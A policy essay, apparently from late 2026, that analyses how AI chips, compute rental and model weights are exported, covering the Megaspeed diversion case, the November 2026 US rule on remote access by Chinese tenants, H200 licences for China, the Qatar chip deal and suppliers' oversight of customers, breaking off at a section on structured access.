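| | Chipmaker | Owner of the chips | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop use | Can refuse further sales and support | Can end the lease or switch the machines off | Can stop only its own work |
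| Inspect use | Only if the buyer has agreed to visits or reports | Can see which tenant uses which chips, and sometimes more | Sees everything it runs |
| Redirect use | No | Can rent the chips to someone else or sell them | Chooses the model and the task |

The chipmaker would keep all the owner's powers if it rented out the chips itself. Selling them passes those powers to the Malaysian company, unless the chips have a built-in way to report their location or shut down.

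The owner can choose who rents its chips because a sale ends most of the maker's legal rights over a product. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about used printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company can't use its patents to control a product after selling it, even if it sold the product abroad. Nvidia can still put conditions in a sales contract, but they bind only the company that signed it, so they wouldn't bind anyone who bought the chips from the Malaysian company.

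After selling its chips, a chipmaker can still refuse the buyer's next order. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia had said before November 2026 that it wouldn't sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. This threat is serious for a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI computing) that needs the latest chips to attract customers. The rapid obsolescence that makes selling chips nearly as profitable as renting them out therefore also gives Nvidia some influence over past buyers. It has much less influence over companies that are satisfied with their old chips.

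### How Chinese developers came to rent restricted chips

Unlike an ordinary sales contract, export controls still apply to a chip after it is resold. Under US rules, an owner in Malaysia needs a licence to send a restricted chip on to China, even if it has never dealt with the US government. Before November 2026, the rules also required a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever in the world the chips were going.

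A company can rent out a chip without exporting it to the customer. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network wasn't subject to its regulations. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, as long as the company receiving the chips wasn't Chinese.

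When BIS took that position, renting out remote computers was a modest business, and the policy made it easier for American cloud companies to serve foreigners. By 2026, giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen. That seems legally right, and the government's permission is the main difference between renting chips and smuggling them.

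### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

Diversion is the physical movement of chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. It can look like a lawful rental business from the outside, since both begin with a large order from a company in Southeast Asia.

The best-known dispute involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, it quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and Bloomberg reported that the amount of hardware it imported did not match the capacity of its declared data centres. Cherney, in Reuters, describes a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate, and police in Singapore said they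 were investigating suspected breaches of local law.

Serving Chinese customers from Malaysia was generally lawful at the time, but Megaspeed could have broken the rules if it moved chips into China without licences, or if it was Chinese in practice despite being registered in Singapore. US investigators were looking into both questions, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it follows all applicable regulations, including US export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China.

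The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account of the investigation on 16 November. Commerce began the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

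A "no sell" listing could be a precaution, so it isn't evidence that Megaspeed did anything wrong. But the dates show that a seller can do little after delivery. Nvidia could refuse to supply more chips, but it couldn't recover the ones Megaspeed already had. The US government could inspect the site with Singapore's help.

Prosecutors have brought charges in other cases. The two departments count seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In one of these, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with an unnamed Southeast Asian company and a changing group of brokers. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies the company as a Bangkok firm important to Thailand's national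 AI effort and reports that officials suspect Alibaba was among several final customers.

Taiwan has charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* cites a prosecutors' document saying that company staff should do an on-site check of anyone buying more than eight high-end AI servers. If the charges are true, some of the sellers' own staff were involved in the illegal exports, and a rule that relies on sellers to check their customers would have failed.

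The total number of diverted chips is uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the supply-chain data behind the estimate, and much of it is private, but they publish some supporting evidence from customs records. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its first destination, so the large gap suggests that many servers reach China through other countries. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is much more typical of AI servers than ordinary ones.

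The customs records are good evidence that expensive servers reach China indirectly, but they don't show which chips are inside or whether the seller had a licence. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case, so some of the servers could be legal. Prices alone can't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The customs figures also leave out chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese tenants.

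### The November 2026 rule

The US government acted against those tenants with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency collects comments.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

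The rule requires a licence for the export or transfer of the chips, depending on who will use them. Some summaries say it treats remote access as an export, which is not quite accurate. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also covers a change of use after delivery. If the Malaysian company bought its 1,000 chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

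The volume becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip. For the faster B200, the threshold equals about 330 chips.

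"Linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system, count together towards the limit, so an operator can't avoid it simply by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. This could affect large cloud companies in particular, because they routinely connect their sites. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

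The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less dangerous, such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. But the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator can't tell by counting chips which of these a tenant is doing. To rely on the exemption, the operator has to trust the tenant or learn something about what the tenant runs.

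Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is again a threat to future supply, so it is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

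A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the customer. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they must file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep importing chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. Neither can serve a large Chinese tenant without permission. The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

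### Where the demand might go

Sellers went further than the rule required. Stan, citing CNBC, reports that within a week, companies that sell Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they wouldn't supply any if even part of the computing power would go to Chinese firms. The rule itself allows about 760 chips. When chips are scarce, a seller that refuses a doubtful customer can easily sell to someone else, so it has good reason to stay far below the limit. Sellers may become less strict if chips become plentiful.

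Owners have put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. Chinese developers have evidently lost access to some computing they had planned to use, while other customers can now rent B300s for less.

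Whether Chinese developers can replace that computing depends partly on what they want it for. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and data centres connected closely enough to do this would probably count as linked. Inference is easier to divide, since a developer could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites and split its users' requests among them. Consistent with this, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad.

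Even one cluster below the limit is useful for training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in late 2024, on H800 chips, which are about as fast as H200s for this work. A cluster of 758 such chips could do the same work in about five months. The reported figure excludes failed experiments, and today's leading models need far more computing. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips but still allows training a good smaller one.

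Chinese chips are the other obvious substitute. In the two-period example, the rival earns 331 if the first supplier sold its chips and 1,111 if it rented them out. If the first supplier has sold no chips in the second-period market and a government bars it from that market, the rival gets all the customers and earns 2,500. By this reasoning, each restriction on American chips makes it more profitable for Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop their own.

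This is a real drawback of the policy, but it may take years to appear. If Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can manufacture, more demand will raise their prices before it raises their output. The new rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, because under it chip manufacturers and packagers have fewer ways to show that such designs are outside the controls. So in the short run, Chinese developers probably can't replace most of the large clusters they lose.

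Smuggling would be worse for the US government than renting. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Johor, the owner can end the lease, and officials can put pressure on the owner. Neither option exists for a smuggled chip inside China, so the United States would lose control if the rule turned tenants into buyers of smuggled chips. However, a smuggled cluster is harder to assemble and repair than a rented one, and sellers' new caution should also make it harder for smugglers to place large orders in Southeast Asia. The rule will probably reduce China's total supply of advanced computing, though by less than the amount of rented computing it removes.

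Export controls still leave a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January 2026, that would let the Commerce Department control remote access itself. Chinese tenants in Virginia are arguably less of a worry than those in Johor, because American inspectors can visit the building without another government's permission.

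## Why governments and firms prefer different modes

A company compares export modes mainly by profit. A government values that profit too, because it brings taxes and jobs, but it also has to consider whether someone could use the capability against it, how much influence it gains over the buyer, and whether a rival country will get the sale instead. For example, renting out Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres to Chinese developers was profitable for Nvidia and the data centre owners, and it gave the tenants computing power they couldn't buy. None of them would have to pay for a cyberattack that a tenant's model later made easier.

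### One chip, two rankings

Suppose an American chipmaker can supply a foreign country in three ways. It can sell chips to a local company, to an American cloud company with a data centre in the country, or to data centres in the United States that serve the country remotely. In the table, the value to the government is the chipmaker's profit plus the other four effects. All the numbers are invented.

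| Option | Chipmaker's profit | Security harm | Influence over the buyer | Jobs at home | Effect on rivals' market share | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to a local company | 100 | −60 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75 |
| Sell to an American cloud company there | 80 | −20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 110 |
| Serve the country from the United States | 50 | −5 | 15 | 30 | −10 | 80 |
| Supply nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

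The chipmaker would sell to the local company, perhaps because an American cloud company bargains harder. The government ranks that option third, and can change the chipmaker's choice by refusing a licence or by charging more than 20 for local sales.

If the local company were based in a closely allied country and the security harm were only 20, selling to it would be worth 115 to the government, and the disagreement would disappear. A government therefore has good reason to want different modes for different countries, even if its companies are willing to sell the same thing to all of them.

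For models, the government may prefer a more open mode than the developer does. Suppose a developer would earn 60 by selling API access to an older model and 20 by publishing the weights. If the government thinks a free American model would displace a Chinese one, values that at 70, and expects 15 of harm from misuse, it would prefer publication, which is worth 75 to it (20 + 70 − 15), compared with 60 for API access. For a frontier model that could help with serious cyberattacks, the harm might be 60, and the government would prefer the API too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models partly because of their "geostrategic value", which developers don't earn as revenue.

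### The case for selling chips widely

In 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States would lose influence if it refused to sell chips to much of the world. They reasoned that other countries would adopt somebody's AI technology, and those that bought American chips would come to depend on American software. If that dependence lasts, it will give the United States influence over them.

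Countries will almost certainly buy from somebody in the long run. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei was offering its Ascend AI chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use 3,000 of the chips, then withdrew the statement.

But those quantities are small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, again with enormous demand in China. A Gulf government that wanted 100,000 chips in 2026 and couldn't buy American ones would probably have had to wait or rent. The claim that someone else will supply the chips is much more plausible for 2030.

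The dependence on software comes mostly from CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its chips. Engineers have spent almost twenty years writing tools that depend on it, and it doesn't run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by Chinese officials, tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. Besides the software problems, the Ascend chips were less stable and exchanged data more slowly than Nvidia's.

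But most AI users work with either general tools such as PyTorch, which run on several makers' chips, or finished models, and never write CUDA code themselves. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. An Nvidia server in Qatar can also run a Chinese open model, so buying American chips doesn't commit a country to American models.

Suppose rewriting its software for another chip would cost a buyer $8 million. If the buyer spends $10 million a year on chips for four years, switching saves money only if the rival's chips are more than 20% cheaper. A buyer that spends $1 billion a year needs a saving of only 0.2%. Its software is probably more complicated, but even if rewriting it cost ten times as much, a 2% saving would cover it. CUDA therefore ties small buyers to Nvidia far more tightly than large ones.

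Small buyers can also reuse the work of large ones. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, a version for Huawei's Ascend chips was available immediately. Each time a large Chinese developer adapts its software to Huawei's chips because it can't get enough of Nvidia's, switching takes less work for a bank in Jakarta too. This is probably the best argument for selling Nvidia chips to Chinese developers. The argument is weaker because Beijing is pushing them towards Huawei anyway, and because AI coding tools are making it easier for everyone to rewrite software for different chips.

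Supporters of wide export often cite telecoms as evidence that a country's choice of technology can last. Small American phone companies bought cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Congress eventually had to provide almost $5 billion to help replace it. But AI servers wear out or become obsolete sooner than most network equipment, so buyers reconsider their suppliers more often. A determined government can also make buyers switch. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, although many Chinese developers would have preferred Nvidia's.

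The United States has gained influence from chips in at least one case. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But G42 was hoping for American chips and investment that it didn't yet have. If the United States had already sold G42 everything it wanted without conditions, G42 would have had less reason to agree. The example supports selling chips with conditions more than selling them widely.

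The start of the argument is also in tension with its end. If Huawei could easily supply G42, G42 would have little to fear from an American threat to stop supplying it, but if Huawei couldn't, refusing to sell wouldn't have handed Huawei the customer. The argument can still work, but only if rivals are weak now and strong later, and countries that buy American chips in the meantime find it hard to switch suppliers.

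### The case for denial

Supporters of denial argue that advanced AI requires large numbers of advanced chips, and that some governments would use it for weapons, cyberattacks or espionage. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave these reasons for its November 2026 rule on remote access. Chinese developers have supplied some of the best evidence that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

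Denying a country chips hurts many harmless users, because the same chips run video recommendations and hospital records. Developers can also partly make up for having fewer chips with better algorithms and distillation, as DeepSeek has, so denial slows a country's AI development but doesn't leave it without capable AI.

Denial also has to be enforceable. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, which suggests that many get through. But smuggling raises the price of chips and makes large clusters harder to build, so imperfectly enforced controls can still reduce the total China obtains.

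The main objection to export controls is that foreign rivals will supply the customers instead. The United States began treating commercial satellites as munitions in 1999, partly to keep its technology out of China. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by marketing a satellite without controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. American companies lost sales, and China still got the launch business.

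Europe already had satellite factories, though. Very few companies can manufacture the best AI chips, and the United States and its allies restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei has more orders for chips than it can fill. The equipment controls make the chip controls more effective, and relaxing the equipment controls would make the satellite comparison much more worrying.

The value of refusing to sell chips depends heavily on how soon a rival can replace them. Suppose selling chips to a country brings the United States 10 units of benefit a year and causes 30 units of security harm a year. After T years, a rival can supply equally good chips, so the harm happens whether or not the United States sells. Over ten years, refusing to sell avoids 30T units of harm. The benefit the United States gives up depends on whether buyers would have stayed with American chips after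 the rival arrived.

| Years until the rival catches up | Harm avoided | Net gain from denial if buyers would have stayed | Net gain from denial if buyers would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | −40 | 40 |
| 4 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| 8 | 240 | 140 | 160 |

If buyers would have stayed after the rival arrived, denial gives up 100 and is worthwhile only when the rival needs more than about three years and four months to arrive. If they would have left, denial gives up only the sales made before then, so it is worthwhile in every row. The case against denial therefore relies heavily on the claim that buyers stay dependent, as does the case for selling widely.

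Denial can also make the rival arrive sooner. If the rival would have taken eight years without the restriction but takes two with it, and buyers would have left in either case, denial avoids 60 of harm and gives up 80 in sales. Someone who thinks Huawei will progress at about the same speed regardless should favour denial much more than someone who thinks American restrictions drive its progress.

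### How American law has treated each mode

American export controls developed around things that physically cross a border. The original ruling on cloud computing was a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) to an unnamed company that had asked whether renting out computing power counted as an export. BIS said it didn't, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality either. BIS made an exception for a provider that knows its service will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons, and warned that Treasury sanctions might apply separately.

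The company had told BIS that a provider couldn't see what its customers were running. This wasn't a problem under the ruling, because there was no export to check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. The user sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. This applied even to foreign governments using encryption software that might have needed a licence if downloaded. API access to a model works in much the same way, so by this reasoning the supplier exports the model's answers without exporting its weights.

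The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, was the first American attempt to control chips and weights together worldwide. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 high-end chips through 2027, unless their data centres or suppliers obtained special authorisation.

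The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any open model was then known to have used. Companies from the United States and its close allies could still place weights in many of their own foreign data centres. The rule would have reinforced what the developers were already doing, since it made it harder to license weights to a foreign customer than to keep them and sell access.

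Open weights were exempt from the licence requirement because American export rules generally don't cover published information, and officials can't usefully restrict a file that anyone can download. The result looks perverse, since a developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to one well-secured hospital in India, but not to publish it for everyone, including the Chinese military. In practice, though, a leading developer was unlikely to publish its best model just to avoid applying for a licence.

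In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, though exporters knew they could ignore it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it in November 2026 and noted that the government had never enforced it.

| Mode | Before 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Late November 2026 |
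|---|---|---|---|
| API access | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement, but the government restricted two Anthropic models in June |
| Closed weights sent to a customer | No control designed for weights | Licence above 10²⁶ training operations, with exceptions | The rule's control no longer exists |
| Open weights | Exempt once published | Exempt | Exempt once published |
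| Hardware sale | Licence for China, the Gulf and some other countries | Licence almost worldwide, with exceptions | Licence for China, the Gulf and some others, now including Malaysia and Singapore |
| Compute rental | Usually outside the rules | Indirect limits through the supply of chips | Licence for the chips if they will serve large Chinese tenants |

The removal leaves a gap in control. A company needs permission to send chips to Qatar, but the AI Diffusion Rule's control no longer stops a developer from sending its closed weights there. Developers' fear of leaks prevents most of the transfers that the rule would have prevented. This is adequate as long as their commercial interest matches the public interest, but a developer in financial trouble might be less careful.

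### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, the United States made it easier to sell some chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to refuse licences for these chips by default, but it now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the change to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 TPP, qualifies, but its newer B200 doesn't.

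The best known is a 50% cap, under which the total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, so China could have at most a third of the two countries' combined total. Because past American sales count, the cap was already quite generous for a chip on sale since 2024. It applies to each product separately, so AMD's chips don't use up Nvidia's allowance.

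Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says. The testing also helped the government collect money, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and chips sent to an American laboratory have to pass through American customs first. President Trump had said the government would take 25% of H200 sales to China, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this kind entering the United States.

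This gives the government a direct financial interest in sales that its security officials may consider dangerous. In the chip example, a charge could push the chipmaker towards a safer option, but here the chipmaker has no safer option, so the charge mostly makes approval more attractive to the government.

Other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The Chinese buyer must explain how it screens its customers and protects the building. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, or who belong to companies based there. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its tenants will give military users remote access to models trained on the chips, or transfer those models' weights to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

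The tests in American laboratories are easy to enforce because they happen before the chips leave. The promises about weights are much harder to enforce, since BIS would have to find out what a Chinese company had trained and where the file went. A model trained on licensed H200s looks the same as one trained on any other chips. Open publication is even more awkward, because it transfers the weights to every possible user at once.

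According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), records released by a US House committee show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, had approval for 150,000 each, and Alibaba for 75,000. The US Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, but that list is separate from the rule's military restrictions.

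The records mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any chips arrived. EconoTimes also cites a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. Two governments had to agree to the trade, and Chinese officials had their own reasons to limit it.

The approvals are difficult to reconcile with the November rule, which set a threshold of about 760 H200s for Chinese tenants in Malaysia. BIS had been willing to let Alibaba own almost a hundred times as many in China, where American officials can't inspect them without Beijing's cooperation. The January rule kept the assumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A government concerned only with control would probably have preferred the chips to be in Malaysia rather than China. Export revenue, trade negotiations with Beijing and a change of mind during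 the year are all possible explanations.

### American packages and Gulf data centres

For friendlier countries, the Trump administration has tried to promote the whole American supply chain. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the packages, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The department had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

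The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group of applicants to offer five things: hardware and cloud services, tools for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Buyers need not take all five. A package for a health ministry, for example, might include servers, a model and record-keeping software, with a local company to train the staff.

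The government presumes that a package meets its test for American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, though a package that misses the target can still qualify. According to the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, said the programme would "support high-value U.S. jobs". Nvidia has much less reason to care where the work takes place, provided it gets the chips. The content test serves a public aim, but it can raise a company's costs.

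The rules allow some foreign models, despite the slogan of a "full American stack". American people or companies must normally own and control at least 51% of the business that owns a model. But a package can include an open model from a country such as France if an American company adapts, secures and supports it. The rules exclude Chinese open models. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can also supply the models or most of the hardware for its own country, as a "National Champion Enterprise". The government seems willing to give up some American sales to win over buyers that would refuse a wholly American system.

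Applicants must state who will build, own and operate the system, but the call doesn't require the operator to be American. A package could be API access from Microsoft's data centres, or it could be servers that a foreign ministry owns and runs. Both would be labelled an "American AI package", though they would leave the United States with very different amounts of control.

Members of a selected group can get faster export licensing, help from American diplomats and priority for federal finance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. They aren't guaranteed a licence or a loan. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would make anyway. Microsoft, for example, needs little help reaching most foreign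 governments. The programme's value depends on the deals that wouldn't have happened without it, such as a sale to a poorer country that was about to choose a subsidised Chinese system. No one can tell from the total of signed contracts how many such deals there were.

In the Gulf, the American government has set conditions on who operates the chips. On 23 November 2026, it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's official replacement for "AI".)

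This split resembles the government's ranking in the chip example, with a concession to a buyer that wants its own chips. Qatar's share for its national company is larger than the one-fifth share that Reuters reported for G42 in a preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. QAI's 100,000 chips are about twice the basic limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country like Qatar.

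The Commerce Department calls the security requirements "rigorous" and says they cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, with BIS monitoring compliance. It hasn't explained how often inspectors can visit, what QAI must report about its tenants or what happens if QAI breaks the terms. The delivery schedule is probably the best reason to expect compliance. If the chips arrive in stages through 2028, Qatar risks losing later shipments if it misuses the early ones. That incentive will be weaker once the last shipment has arrived.

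BIS can also pressure governments in ways that no chipmaker can. In the November rule, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own exports to the United States, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the American export control system. A country like Malaysia, which sells a great deal to the United States, may fear limits on those sales more than losing chips.

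### China's order of preference

China's position is almost the reverse of the American one, because Chinese companies have good models and not enough chips. A developer that releases a model's weights needs no chips for that model after training unless it also hosts it. The "AI Plus" plan supports international cooperation and open-source AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, emphasizing sharing AI with poorer countries. A country that adopts a free Chinese model may later buy Chinese cloud services, and even if it doesn't, it has less reason to pay an American developer.

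The Chinese government doesn't appear to require openness, since officials evidently tolerated both Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. They could become less tolerant of open releases if a model could help foreign hackers attack Chinese systems. Officials would then have to weigh the public benefit of spreading Chinese technology against harm that would extend beyond Moonshot.

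Hosted services face fewer Chinese rules abroad than at home. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer such as Alibaba can offer a model to customers abroad without following the domestic content rules, though other laws on data and national security still apply. Foreign distrust and a shortage of chips limit these exports more than Chinese regulation does.

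Beijing is more protective of unpublished technology. Its list of restricted technology exports has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave it a say over the sale of TikTok's American business. In January 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with rules including those on technology exports. China therefore supports giving away finished models but is wary of letting a foreign company buy the methods and team behind them. The team is worth much more than a copy of its current model because it can produce the next one.

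Chips are the Chinese government's least preferred export of the three, because every Ascend chip that Huawei sells in Riyadh is one that a Chinese developer can't use. A few thousand chips abroad may be useful as advertising, but a large export programme would slow down Chinese AI. Huawei might earn more from a Saudi buyer than from a state-backed one at home, but the government would still have reason to prefer the domestic sale.

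Chinese officials also disagree with the country's AI companies about importing chips. Alibaba and ByteDance want the best chips available now, but the government wants them to buy from Huawei so that China depends less on the United States later. By pressing companies to avoid Nvidia, the government restricts China's own access even to chips that Washington is willing to sell, and gives Huawei the customers that American supporters of wide export wanted US firms to keep.

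## Oversight: what a supplier can see and limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires Chinese buyers of H200 chips to screen their remote users, and the agreement with Qatar has similar conditions. These conditions are worth little unless someone can tell whether the buyer meets them. A government can rarely do that alone, so enforcement depends largely on what the supplier can see.

Oversight is a supplier's ability to observe and limit how customers use a capability while supply continues. It differs from revocability, the ability to end the use of something already delivered. The owner of a rented server can switch it off without knowing what the tenant was doing. A chipmaker may know which city its chips are in but be unable to shut them down. Legal liability doesn't guarantee oversight. A contract can make a hospital pay if its copy of a model leaks, but the developer still has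 to discover the leak. A supplier that watches its customers may also behave badly, which is a matter for regulators and outside auditors.

Full oversight takes four powers: knowing who the user is, seeing what the user does, limiting it, and changing the safeguards after delivery.

| Mode | Who the user is | What the user does | Limits on use | Changes after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Account holder; sometimes a verified identity | Requests and answers, with exceptions | Filters and quotas | Yes, for every user at once |
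| Licensed weights | The licensee, but not its users | What the licensee reports | Contract, plus whatever training built in | Only if the licensee installs them |
| Open weights | Unknown | Unknown | Whatever training built in | None for existing copies |
| Hardware sale | The buyer | Sometimes the chips' location | Number of chips sold | Few, and mostly with the buyer's help |
| Compute rental | The tenant | Amount of computing, rarely its purpose | Number of chips and hours | Rental terms, but not the tenant's model |

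### Structured access

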